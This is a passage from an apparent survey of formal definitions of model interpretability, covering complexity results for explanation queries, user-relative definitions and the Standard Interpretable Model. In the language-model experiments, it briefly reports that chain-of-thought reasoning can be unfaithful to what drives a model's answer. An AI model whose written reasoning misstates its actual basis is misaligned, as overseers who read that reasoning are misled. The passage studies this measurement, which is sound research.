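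For a diagram, a computer can find the fewest changes that would reverse a decision by working backwards from the final decisions. The lender's majority vote can be a diagram that asks about the job, then the payment record, then the home if the first two answers differ. For the applicant at (1, 1, 0), the question about the home leads to refusal with no further change. Reaching that question takes one change, either a bad payment record or the loss of the job, so the minimum is 1. The method visits each question once, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the diagram.

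More surprisingly, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree. Every path to the opposite answer conflicts with at least one fact about the applicant, and a sufficient reason must include at least one such fact for each path. In the majority vote, one path to refusal conflicts only with the payment record and another only with the job, so the reason must include both. A large tree may have thousands of these paths, each conflicting with several facts, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding the fewest facts that rule out every path.

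### Why the queries are hard for networks

A hardness proof shows that a fast method for answering the query would also solve a problem known to be hard. For the minimum change query, that problem is vertex cover. An example is placing as few cameras as possible at a town's junctions so that every street has a camera on at least one end. The problem is NP-complete, and no fast method is known for large maps.

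A small ReLU network can check whether every street on a map has a camera at one or both ends. Suppose the map has four junctions in a row, A, B, C and D, joined by three streets. The network has one input per junction, which is 1 if the junction has a camera and 0 otherwise, and one unit per street. The unit for the street from A to B computes max(0, 1 − A − B), which is 1 if neither junction has a camera and 0 otherwise. The score is minus the sum of the three units, and the network outputs yes if the score is at least 0, which happens only when every street has a camera.

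With no cameras, the score is −3 and the answer is no. The smallest number of inputs that must change to make the answer yes is the smallest number of cameras that covers the map, which here is two, at B and C. A computer can build such a network for any map, with one unit per street, so a fast method for finding minimum changes in networks would also solve every camera problem, and therefore every problem in NP. Barceló and colleagues use a slightly longer version of this argument, in which ReLU units imitate the AND, OR and NOT gates of a logical circuit. They use the same construction to prove the result on counting.

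The camera network is small, every unit has a plain meaning, and anyone can describe what the network does in a sentence. It satisfies Lipton's decomposability as well as any model could. But finding the best arrangement of inputs is hard, and can remain hard even for someone who understands every part. The definition therefore measures something different from the readability of a model's parts.

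### Shallow and deep networks

These proofs need only a few layers, so the classes in the table can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity to distinguish them. It treats one feature of a problem, such as the number k of inputs that may change, separately from the problem's overall size.

Vertex cover shows why this helps. One known method takes a number of steps roughly proportional to 2^k times the size of the map. With ten cameras, 2^k is only 1,024, so the method remains practical on a large map. Trying every set of ten junctions out of 1,000 would mean checking about 2.6 × 10^23 sets. For some other NP-complete problems, researchers believe that no method exists whose exponential growth depends only on k. They arrange these problems in levels, using hierarchies such as one based on the depth of circuits made of majority votes.

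For a network with 3t + 3 layers, where t is any positive whole number, the minimum-change query is hard for level t of this hierarchy and belongs to level 3t + 7. The query therefore belongs to level 10 for six-layer networks (t = 1) and is hard for level 11 for 36-layer networks (t = 11). If higher levels really are harder, six-layer networks are strictly more interpretable than 36-layer networks.

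This only loosely supports the common belief that deeper networks are harder to interpret. The theorem doesn't show that a 12-layer network is harder to interpret than a six-layer one, because its upper and lower bounds are too far apart. It covers only the minimum-change query and networks whose weights have few digits. It also assumes that the levels are all different, which is at least as strong an assumption as P ≠ NP.

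### Ensembles of trees and linear models

Later papers applied the same approach to other models, and to the search for circuits, the working parts inside a network. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, in which several models vote on each prediction. All four queries are as hard to answer for an ensemble of trees or linear models as for a neural network. They are no harder for an ensemble of networks than for a single network, because a computer can quickly merge the networks into one.

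Finding the minimum change for an ensemble of trees is as hard as vertex cover even when each tree tests at most two inputs, because the difficulty comes from the voting. In the camera problem, a small tree for each street can test whether either end has a camera. For a map with three streets, the ensemble also includes two trees that always vote no. A majority of the five then requires all three street trees to vote yes, so the ensemble gives the same answer as the camera network.

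Reducing the number of models in an ensemble helps only when the models are trees. A computer can then try every combination of one leaf from each tree, check whether any input reaches all the chosen leaves, and work out the resulting vote. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, which is manageable, whereas 100 such trees give 10^200. For any fixed number of trees, minimum change, checking a sufficient reason and counting are therefore in P. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for one tree.

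In an ensemble of linear models, two members are enough to make minimum change and checking a sufficient reason hard. Suppose an applicant must pass two scores, one requiring the chosen inputs to add up to at least 20 and the other requiring them to add up to at most 20, so that only inputs totaling exactly 20 lead to approval. Deciding whether any selection from a long list of large numbers adds up to an exact total is the NP-complete subset-sum problem. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is already Σ₂ᵖ-hard with five linear models, and counting is hard with just one. The subset-sum argument needs large weights, so it does not apply to two short points scores.

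Bassan and colleagues conclude that developers who care about interpretability should prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. That is reasonable advice for getting fast answers to these queries, but it may be poor advice for someone who wants to read the model. For example, people can read the curves of an explainable boosting machine, even though those curves come from many small trees.

### Additive models without interactions

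A computer can rank an additive model's inputs as it would a perceptron's if it can work out how far each one-input function could lower the score. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that this depends on the types of input and function. If each input has only a few possible values, the computer can try them all, and the first three queries are in P whether the functions are curves, trees or networks. For a continuous input such as income, the queries are still in P if the functions are cubic splines (smooth curves made of simple pieces). If the functions are neural networks, checking a sufficient reason becomes coNP-complete and minimum change NP-complete, as for general networks. Such a network can produce a zigzag like Hanin and Rolnick's, and the lowest point might be on any of its exponentially many teeth. A lender could avoid this difficulty by rounding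 incomes into a few bands.

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have good methods in practice. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) find smallest sufficient reasons with a verifier, a program that proves whether any input in a given range can make a network break a stated condition. A single verification query is NP-hard in general, and finding the smallest sufficient reason for an ordinary network may require exponentially many queries. The paper also uses a narrower notion of a sufficient reason, in which the other inputs can vary only within a small distance of their actual values.

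The method first uses the verifier to estimate how far each subnetwork could move the score towards the opposite decision, halving the range with each query until the estimates are precise enough to rank the inputs. It then searches the ranking, again by halving, for the smallest number of top inputs that guarantees the decision. The number of queries in this second stage grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, and the total for both stages is at most proportional to the size of the model.

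Suppose an applicant's score is 3 points above the cut-off, and the four inputs could lower it by 5, 2.5, 1 and 1 points. If the first two stay fixed, the others can lower the score by only 2 points, so the first two are a sufficient reason. No single input is enough. The usual method for general networks starts with all the inputs and drops them one at a time as long as the decision remains guaranteed. If it drops the 2.5-point input first, it can't drop any of the others, so it ends with a reason of three inputs even though a reason of two exists.

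On breast cancer data, the new method's reasons had 4.0 inputs on average, compared with about 16 for two versions of the usual method, and it took 36 seconds, while they took more than 630. On the FICO credit data, its reasons had 5.6 inputs, compared with 15.6 and 9.5, but it was slower, taking 318 seconds compared with 146 and 250.

The same experiments also suggest that a smooth-looking chart of a neural additive model may be a poor basis for a guarantee about a particular applicant. People usually draw the model's curves by sampling points, which can miss a narrow dip. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, only 31% of the resulting reasons on one credit dataset, and 25% on the FICO data, were sufficient.

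### How interactions bring the hardness back

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) allows each function in the sum to depend on several inputs. It states that finding the smallest sufficient reason is then Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as for a general network, even if a constant bounds the number of inputs each function uses. If the standard assumptions are right, the linear limit on verification queries therefore no longer holds in general.

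Their proof appears to have a gap. It starts from logical formulas whose terms each have at most a constant number of variables, but it also requires one term to contain every variable, which would leave too few variables for the problem to be hard. The result still follows from the work on ensembles, because a vote among many tiny trees is a sum of functions that each use a few inputs. Bassan and colleagues had already proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason for such a vote is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

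The theorem does not specify the constant, so it does not establish that interactions between pairs of inputs are enough to make a query hard. They are enough for minimum change, because the camera network is a sum of functions that each depend on two junctions, and finding its minimum change is as hard as vertex cover. Without interactions, the same query on yes-or-no inputs would be in P.

Refaeli and colleagues also identify two cases in which a linear number of rounds of verification is enough. The first uses a stricter notion of a sufficient reason. Suppose a score is the sum of one function of x1 and x2 and another of x2 and x3, and the applicant is at (1, 0, 1). With x1 and x3 fixed, the functions have these values:

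| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Function of x1 and x2 | −2 | 3 |
| Function of x2 and x3 | 3 | −2 |
| Score | 1 | 1 |

The score is 1 either way, so x1 and x3 are a sufficient reason in the ordinary sense. In the strict version, x2 can have a different value in each function. If x2 is 0 in the first function and 1 in the second, the score is −4, so x1 and x3 fail the strict test. No real applicant has two values of x2, but allowing them means a computer can analyse each function separately. Any reason that passes the strict test is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, though it may not be the smallest such reason.

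In the second case, the model's inputs interact only within small groups. If income interacts with missed payments, and missed payments interact with age, the method treats all three as one block. As long as every block is small, the blocks behave like the separate inputs of an ordinary additive model, and the method finds the smallest reason in the ordinary sense.

Both methods were tested on nine tabular datasets, using models with pairs of inputs. The method for small groups gave smaller reasons on average than two one-at-a-time methods on all nine datasets, and it was the fastest on seven. On German credit data, its reasons used 31% of the inputs, compared with 66% and 55% for the one-at-a-time methods. The strict version was faster than both alternatives on eight datasets but gave the smallest average reason on only four. On the FICO data, even the method for small groups took about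 12 minutes per explanation, compared with about 50 for the alternatives.

Larger interactions made the task harder. On bike rental data, raising the limit from two inputs per function to four increased a standard measure of fit from 0.916 to 0.930, but the method no longer solved every case. Verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art networks, so these results apply to fairly small models for tabular data.

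### How well the definition fits

The definition compares whole classes of models, so it can't be used to call a particular trained model interpretable or a black box. Complexity classes describe how the work of answering a query grows as the number of inputs increases without limit, but a single model has a fixed number of inputs. For example, the three-input majority vote can be written as a perceptron, a diagram or a ReLU network, and anyone can answer all four queries about it in any of these forms. For the same reason, the definition can't determine whether COMPAS is a black box.

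The results also concern the worst case, so a class counts as hard even if only some of its members are. The camera networks were constructed for a proof, not trained. Hanin and Rolnick found that trained networks had far fewer linear regions than specially built ones, so trained networks may also be easier to query than the theorems suggest. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for features of models that better predict difficulty in practice.

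A decision tree with a million nodes counts as easy for three of the four queries, although nobody could read it. A computer can find the minimum change in a few million steps, which takes well under a second. The definition also favors trees because it measures work relative to the size of the model. Any network with 30 yes-or-no inputs can be converted into a tree with up to about a billion leaves, and a computer can then find the minimum change in time proportional to the size of the tree. The conversion doesn't make the answer easier to get, because the tree can be so large.

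Some short, readable models count as hard. A decision set is an unordered list of if-then rules with a default answer. For the camera problem, it could have one rule per street, such as "if neither A nor B has a camera, answer no", and answer yes by default. Each rule is easy to understand, but finding the minimum change is again as hard as vertex cover. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, find more generally that some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets than for decision trees. They conclude that models differ in which kinds of explanation they support and how much computation those explanations take, and that a simple division into interpretable and uninterpretable models leaves out these differences.

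The ranking of perceptrons and diagrams also depends on the query. Perceptrons are more interpretable if the lender wants the smallest sufficient reason, but diagrams are more interpretable if it wants to count completions. This agrees with Räz's doubt that interpretability has a single scale, but it means the definition gives a ranking only after someone chooses the queries.

That choice can matter a great deal. Many researchers consider sufficient reasons too rigid, because a single strange input can disqualify a set of facts that almost always leads to the same decision. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) therefore studies reasons that preserve a prediction with some minimum probability. For a single prediction, adding a fact to the reason can lower that probability. In the majority vote, 50% of all possible applicants are approved, but only 25% of those without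 a home are, so fixing the lack of a home lowers the probability for the approved applicant at (1, 1, 0). Averaged over all applicants, fixing a fact never lowers the probability that the decision stays the same. Fixing whether each applicant owns a home raises that average from 50% to 62.5%.

This difference has a large effect on complexity. Finding a probabilistic reason with no redundant facts is NP-hard for a single prediction, even from a decision tree, but finding one for the average over a fixed dataset takes polynomial time for any model, including a large neural network.

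The difficulty also depends on which inputs are considered possible. A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other inputs, including applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, consider explanations that use a second model to exclude unrealistic inputs. The combined task is then at least as hard as explaining the second model, which may have to be a neural network. In that case, some explanations of a decision tree that were in P become NP-hard.

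All of the separations depend on unproven assumptions about complexity classes. If P = NP, then coNP and Σ₂ᵖ would also equal P, and the rankings for the first three queries would disappear. Counting might still be hard, because nobody knows whether P = NP would make #P problems easy. By this definition, a proof that P = NP would make neural networks as interpretable as linear scores on the first three queries, which seems odd because the networks' weights would be no easier to read.

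Barceló and colleagues note that most definitions of interpretability refer to people and are subjective. They do not claim to have found the right definition, and describe their work as a study of how well a formal notion matches "folklore wisdom regarding a subjective concept". By that standard the results are fairly encouraging, since networks are the hardest class and depth seems to make them harder. They leave open the problem of finding a more robust definition that does not depend on particular queries. The theorems are most useful for deciding what a lender can promise. A lender using a linear score or a tree can quickly tell every refused applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval, but no known method is guaranteed to do this quickly for every large network.

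## Definitions relative to a user

Barceló and colleagues define interpretability in terms of a computer rather than a person, which allowed them to prove theorems but left out who is trying to understand the model. A lender's data scientist can understand a logistic regression that most applicants can't. Several definitions therefore treat interpretability as a relation between a model and a person, so the same model can be interpretable to the data scientist and a black box to the applicant.

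Informal definitions of interpretability relative to a user are common. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define it as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) discusses several others. For Miller (2019), a model is interpretable to the extent that someone observing it can grasp what caused its decision. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) call a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results.

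A person can meet one of these conditions without the others. A broker who has sent hundreds of applicants to a lender may predict its decisions well without knowing what causes them. An applicant who learns that a third missed payment caused a refusal understands the cause of that decision, but may be unable to predict the lender's decisions about other applicants. The formal definitions mostly build on prediction. Anyone can test whether a prediction is correct, whereas "understand" is as vague here as it was for Doran and colleagues.

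### One system interpretable by another

*The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (Pan and Zhang, 2021) treats the person and the model as systems that process information. The model is δ-interpretable by the person on a given input if the person can also process that input and the two outputs differ by less than δ. The degree u to which the model is interpretable by the person is the share of inputs that pass this test.

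Suppose a person scores applicants with the linear loan formula, while the lender uses the loan network.

| Applicant | Person's score | Network's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (5, 2) | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| (10, 3) | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| (5, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

For these four applicants, the degree is 25% if δ is 0.5 and 75% if δ is 2. At the looser setting of 2, the person counts as understanding the network's decision on the applicant at (10, 3), even though the person would approve that applicant and the network refuses.

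A stricter version also requires the intermediate results to match. At (7, 2), the network computes 3 and 1 on the way to 0.5, while the person gets the same score by adding 3.5 and −2 to −1. Because these steps differ, the network fails the strict test if δ is small. The person may take extra steps that match nothing in the model, so the relation is not symmetric. In either version, two copies of the same enormous network are perfectly interpretable by each other, so the definition is useful only when one side is a person.

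Pan and Zhang concluded that they couldn't express a user's thought process as a formula. One person may recognise a handwritten 4 as an angle crossed by a vertical line, another as a vertical line joined to a plus sign, and many people just see a 4. There may be infinitely many such processes, and scientists know too little about human cognition to formalise them.

Pan and Zhang therefore consulted a user instead. They trained small image networks one layer at a time, showed the user what each unit responded to, kept the units the user found meaningful and retrained the rest. On handwritten digits, the resulting network was 98.4% accurate, the same as an ordinary network, but it had only two intermediate layers. The user's yes or no about each unit replaced the definition, and Pan and Zhang never measured u or δ between a network and a person.

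### Predicting and translating in either order

The definition in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* lets the person and the model use different vocabularies. It has three ingredients:

- m is the model, which turns an input x into an output.
- h is the user's own model, meaning the way the user would reach a conclusion.
- τ (tau) is a translation of the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms.

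The model is interpretable to the user if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

On the left, the model predicts and the user translates its output. On the right, the user translates the input and then predicts. Barbiero and colleagues call this condition inference equivariance, because a function is equivariant when transforming its input gives the same result as transforming its output.

Suppose Ana, a loan adviser, reasons only in if-then rules. She describes applicants by two facts, whether they earn at least 30,000 and whether they have missed three or more payments. Her rule is to say "yes" to anyone who earns at least 30,000 and has missed fewer than three. We can compare her with the loan tree on the applicant at (7, 2):

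1. The tree approves the applicant, and Ana translates "approve" as "yes".
2. Ana translates (7, 2) as "earns at least 30,000, fewer than three missed payments", and her rule gives "yes".

Her two facts allow only four kinds of applicant, and the answers agree for all four. The tree is therefore interpretable to Ana.

The linear loan score is not interpretable to Ana, whatever rule she adopts. It approves the applicant at (7, 2) but refuses the one at (4, 2), whose score is −1. Both applicants have the same description in Ana's terms, so any rule of hers treats them alike. Barbiero and colleagues would call the score partially interpretable to her, because the condition still holds for some applicants.

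Ana can do better with a richer vocabulary. The linear score sets a minimum income for each number of missed payments, so if nobody has missed more than ten, 11 rules reproduce every decision. The loan network also takes 11 rules, with minimum incomes of 5,000, 25,000, 65,000, 105,000 and so on. Someone who likes formulas would find the linear score simpler, but Ana would find the two equally simple.

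Inference equivariance depends only on a model's mapping, not on the weights that implement it, so the 1,000-unit network that computes the same loan score as the three-term formula is exactly as interpretable to Ana. Barbiero and colleagues suggest that a user who also wants to understand the parameters can include them among the things to translate and predict from.

### Three problems and three further conditions

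Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concede in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) that predicting a model's outputs is necessary for interpretability but not sufficient. They identify three problems with inference equivariance and add a condition to address each.

One problem is that nobody can check every input. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years.

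The added condition, information invariance, requires the model to compress the input into a much smaller representation that keeps everything relevant to the prediction. If ten yes-or-no features can hold that information, the user has only 2^10 = 1,024 combinations to check. In the loan tree example, Ana's two facts similarly reduced every possible income and payment record to four cases.

However, the shorter check covers only the step from the features to the prediction. Someone still has to check that the model extracts the right features from the image, and in practice a large network usually extracts them. Counting every input also exaggerates the difficulty for models of a known form. If Ana knows that a score is linear in 100 yes-or-no inputs, she can recover it completely with 101 queries, just as three queries were enough to recover the lender's secret formula.

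A translation can also be wrong even if every prediction is correct, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Suppose Ana's translation swaps her two facts, so that she describes high earners as reliable payers and vice versa. The tree approves only people who are both, so Ana still predicts every decision correctly. But when the tree refuses an applicant at (7, 3) because of missed payments, she will tell this applicant, who earns 70,000, to earn more. The 2025 paper has a similar example in which the meanings of Latin number words are swapped.

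The remedy, concept-closure invariance, starts by defining a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects. The objects must be exactly those that fit all the descriptions, and the descriptions must be exactly those that fit all the objects. A translation is sound if the new term applies to the same objects as the old one. In Barbiero and colleagues' example, "black" may become "noir" but not "un", the French word for "one".

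Ana's mistaken translation fails this test because high earners and reliable payers are not the same people. If they were the same people in all the lender's records, checking those records could not reveal the mistake. The 2025 paper acknowledges that in such cases the right translation cannot be identified without more information, such as extra labelled examples.

The last problem is that someone can match a model's outputs without understanding how it behaves. Structural invariance therefore requires the model to belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues compare a student, who can think only in terms of a weighted sum, with a researcher, who also knows nonlinear functions such as max(0, z). The model gives one probability if exactly one of two inputs is present and another otherwise, as with the two biomarkers that additive models could not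 capture. No weighted sum can produce this pattern, so the model is not interpretable to the student. The researcher can write it using x1 + x2 − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

This solves only part of the problem. The classes consist of mappings, so the disguised 1,000-unit network belongs to the class of linear functions and satisfies structural invariance for the student. The student could predict all its outputs without knowing what any of its units does. That would matter to an engineer who had to repair the network, though probably not to an applicant.

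### The Standard Interpretable Model

Much the same team went on to turn these ideas into a recipe for building models. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, start with a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary, a meaning for every term in it and limited time or computing power. They propose three premises about what makes a model interpretable to such a user:

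- Concept alignment: the model gives each term the same meaning as the user does.
- Concept dependency: the model's prediction depends only on those concepts.
- Tractable combination: the model combines the concepts in a way that the user can work through.

They then restate each premise as a symmetry, a rule about what must stay the same when something else changes. They use each symmetry to derive a constraint, a quantity that is zero exactly when the symmetry holds. The user's predictions are no longer a separate condition but are supposed to follow from the three premises.

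Concept alignment requires that any change that raises a concept in the user's judgement also raises the model's score for it, by any amount. If Ana thinks that another missed payment makes an applicant riskier, the model's "risk" score has to go up. The constraint penalises the model for every pair of cases that it doesn't rank the way the user does. In a small experiment, a network trained to copy people's scores had the lowest average error of three models but violated their ranking most often. A close numerical fit is therefore weak evidence that a model's score for a concept tracks what its users mean by the word.

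For concept dependency, any change that leaves all the concepts alone must leave the prediction alone. The constraint is

1 − ‖Q_cᵀQ_f‖² / rank(∇f) = 0,

where ∇f (the gradient) lists how fast the output changes with each input, Q_f describes the directions in which the output changes, and Q_c describes the directions in which the concepts change. For a model with a single score, the left side is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies outside the concepts.

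Suppose the lender adds half a point to the linear loan score for every year at the current address, but Ana's concepts are only income and missed payments. The gradient is (0.5, −1, 0.5) and its squared entries are 0.25, 1 and 0.25, so the violation is 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. If the lender recorded time at the address in months, the last entry of the gradient would be 0.042 and the violation about 0.001, although every applicant would get the same score. A violation of zero has a clear meaning, but values above zero depend partly on the units.

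For tractable combination, the designer describes the functions a user can handle by specifying a change that leaves them as they are. For example, replacing each value of a linear function with the average of its values at equal distances on either side leaves the function unchanged. At c = 3, the function f(c) = c gives 3, which is also the average of its values at 2 and 4. The function f(c) = c² gives 9, but the average of its values at 2 and 4 is 10. The constraint for linear functions is that the second derivative, which measures how the slope changes, must be zero.

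A developer can add the three constraints to the training error as penalties, much as in Rudin's optimisation problem, or build them into the model's architecture. Penalties don't guarantee that the constraints hold on new inputs. When Barbiero and colleagues penalised violations of concept dependency at one point, the prediction followed the concept near that point but not elsewhere. An architecture can guarantee dependency everywhere, as in a concept bottleneck model, which first computes a score for each concept and then predicts from those scores alone. Concept alignment is harder to guarantee. Barbiero and colleagues surveyed existing methods and found none that builds it into the architecture, and they leave open how to do so efficiently at scale.

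### Experiments on language models

Barbiero and colleagues used the dependency constraint to test chain-of-thought explanations, the written reasoning that a language model produces along with its answer. They prompted Qwen2.5 repeatedly and measured how much its predictions depended on directions outside those that affected the written reasoning. On a scale from 0 (no violation) to 1, the scores were consistently above 0.8. They conclude that the reasoning doesn't count as an interpretable explanation, which fits earlier findings that such reasoning can be unfaithful. But the score measures how far two sets of directions overlap, so it doesn't show how the answer would have changed if the reasoning had been different.

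Barbiero and colleagues also examined Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the model divides its internal representation into known concepts, discovered concepts and a residual, which contains whatever the concepts leave out. There are about 33,000 known concepts, which have human labels, and about 101,000 discovered ones. The violation fell below 0.1 once the researchers included the 500 or so most active known concepts, about 1.5% of the 33,000.

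That is a much better result than for chain-of-thought explanations, but Barbiero and colleagues left the discovered concepts out of the calculation, so the test doesn't establish that the complete model relies almost entirely on labelled concepts. They also admit that 500 concepts are too many for a person to inspect. When they switched off all but 16, the predictions depended only on those 16 but were less accurate.

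The main experiment compared five small language models trained from scratch on simple stories. One was an ordinary opaque model with 4.2 million parameters. The other four predicted each token from 623 concepts that software had extracted from the text, and three of these also had a residual. Perplexity, the measure of performance, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The researchers also altered individual concepts to see how much the predictions changed.

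| Model | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | lowest | no concepts to change |
| Concepts only | over 10 times the opaque model's | strong |
| Concepts plus an unrestricted residual | within a small factor of the opaque model's | about a third as strong |
| Steerling-like model | within a small factor of the opaque model's | weakest |
| Concepts plus an isolated residual | lowest of the four concept models | about two thirds as strong |

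Barbiero and colleagues' model with the isolated residual did best overall. Setting a group of related concepts to 1 instead of 0 more than doubled the probability of the matching words, as it did in the concepts-only model. This control could help someone steer what a model writes.

The paper's abstract goes further, stating that these models match equivalent opaque ones without compromising interpretability. The detailed results show only that the residual closes "most of the perplexity gap". The model with the isolated residual had 6.0 million parameters, over 40% more than the opaque one. All five models were tiny, with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens.

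### What the residual does to the trade-off

Barbiero and colleagues conclude from these results and the theory that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Whether they are right depends on how one counts the residual.

Suppose a lender adds a residual to the linear loan score, which a large network calculates from the applicant's full bank history. An applicant at (7, 2) scores 0.5 on the readable part. If the residual is −0.8, the total is −0.3 and the lender refuses the loan. Another applicant with the same income and missed payments has a residual of 0.2, so the total is 0.7 and the lender approves the loan.

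The paper places two requirements on a residual. Isolation means that the residual can't alter the readable part, so the formula still gives exactly 0.5 for both applicants. Consistency means that changing a concept has the same effect on the total as on the readable part. Ana can then tell the refused applicant that one fewer missed payment would have raised the total to 0.7 and led to approval. With an unrestricted residual, she might not know this about the model, because the residual could cancel the change.

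But Ana can't predict either decision from the facts she knows. The two applicants have identical concepts and different outcomes, which concept dependency was meant to exclude. Barbiero and colleagues list their story model as satisfying this condition, but only its readable part can satisfy it. They acknowledge that the 623 concepts don't contain enough information to predict the next token. Switching off the residual raised the model's perplexity to about that of the concepts-only model.

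So the experiment does contain a large trade-off. The part of the model that meets all three premises predicts far less accurately than the whole model, which doesn't meet them. A fairer conclusion is that developers can attach a readable and controllable part to an accurate model without losing much accuracy. This is useful, but it doesn't make the accurate predictions interpretable.

Better concepts might reduce how much the model relies on the residual. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability both improved as the company increased its training compute roughly a thousandfold. The company also reports that Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B on average across seven benchmarks, despite using less compute. But those two models date from 2023, and Guide Labs has an obvious interest in the result.

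### Whether anyone knows the user's limits

All these definitions need a description of the user. Pan and Zhang gave up on writing one. The January 2026 paper states that the properties of the user's mental models are "assumed to be given". The story experiment had no human participants and used a list of 623 software-generated concepts as the "user".

Assumptions about the user can easily be wrong. For example, the assumption that users reason in linear formulas would probably have been false for most of the people in Slack and colleagues' experiment, who struggled with even a small logistic regression.

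The same doubt about size applies to the story models. They count as tractable because the step from concepts to tokens is linear, but each token's score can have up to 623 terms, or about 1,246 operations. Barbiero and colleagues remark that no human can meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions. Linearity does not limit the length of the formula, although a designer could add a sparsity condition.

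They reply that which premises suit a given user is an empirical question, to be settled by studying people, but whether a model satisfies those premises is a mathematical question that needs no user study. They compare choosing premises to choosing postulates in geometry, where different postulates give different but equally consistent systems.

Defining interpretability relative to a user is a good reply to the complaint that it is too subjective to define, and to the computer scientist Kevin Murphy, who wrote in 2023 that there would never be a universal mathematical definition. But a lender who wants to know whether applicants understand its model still has to ask them, because the definition doesn't settle that empirical question.

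### Translations that do all the work

Another objection, which the 2025 paper accepts, is that "in principle, any function is interpretable" given a suitable translation and user model. For instance, Ana could translate each application submitted to a trillion-parameter network as either "the sort the network approves" or "the sort the network refuses". Her rule would be to say "yes" to the first sort. She would match every decision, but only because the translation already included the network's whole calculation. Researchers face the same difficulty when they try to match a network's internal activity to a simple algorithm.

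The later conditions are partly a response to this. "The sort the network approves" isn't one of Ana's existing concepts, so a sound translation can't use it.

But people do have the concept of a creditworthy applicant. Suppose a huge network gives each application a creditworthiness score that ranks applicants just as Ana would, and the lender approves everyone above a certain score. The score agrees with Ana's judgement, the decision depends only on the score, and the rule is very simple, so the model meets all three premises of the Standard Interpretable Model. Yet nobody can say how the network gets from a bank history to the score, and an applicant who disputes the score learns nothing from the rule.

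Defenders could answer that people apply many concepts without being able to say how. Ana may recognise a face or a forged signature this way. If a concept is that familiar, a user may need only evidence that the model applies it correctly. This seems reasonable for "red" or "round", but much less so for "creditworthy", because the applicant and the lender may disagree about whether the applicant is creditworthy. A useful definition would therefore need to limit how much of the decision a single concept can contain, and the three premises don't include such a limit.

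### Whether anyone needs the concept

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan rejects a premise that all these definitions share, arguing that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property such as sparsity captures it. Krishnan adds that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. In Krishnan's view, they can often achieve these goals without interpreting the algorithm, and treating interpretability as the problem hides the other solutions.

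A lender could, for example, check for one kind of discrimination by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. It could also compare how often the model wrongly refuses applicants from different groups. Neither check requires anyone to understand the model, so both would work on a black box.

The Standard Interpretable Model is an attempt to supply the precise meaning that Krishnan found missing. But its premises change with the user and the task, so it is a template for many definitions. A designer has to know what a user wants to do before choosing among them, and by then it may be simpler to test directly whether the user can do it. Barbiero and colleagues note that some interpretability researchers have begun to call for work tied to concrete outcomes, but they object that such calls give no guidance on how to design a model.

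A stronger reply to Krishnan is that outside tests find only the faults someone thought to look for. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought of testing a three-bathroom apartment only after reading their model's coefficients. Similarly, a defendant with a five-line arrest score can spot that a clerk entered the wrong number of prior arrests.

European law gives Krishnan some support. No test for discrimination could have satisfied the Austrian phone customer's right to an explanation. But the Court of Justice suggested explaining how different data would have affected the result, and a company could do that even with a black box.

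## Finding meaningful parts inside trained deep networks

A large deep network, as trained, does not meet most of the definitions above. But it may still contain meaningful parts, in the form of patterns across units, as in the example of lipstick and wild boars. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of such parts. Researchers either analyse a trained network or change the training to make the parts easier to see. In both cases they need a way to tell real parts from ones they have imagined.

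### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose such a test in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) and regard it as the theoretical foundation of the field. A simple algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching units in the network. Unlike the inference equivariance of Barbiero and colleagues, which compares only inputs and outputs, causal abstraction also compares the effects of changing intermediate results.

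Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network L and the algorithm H as causal models, meaning lists of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by holding a variable at 1. Matching L to H takes three things:

- Each variable in H has its own group of units in L. The groups don't overlap, and some units may belong to none.
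- A translation τ turns the values of each group of units into a value of the matching variable.
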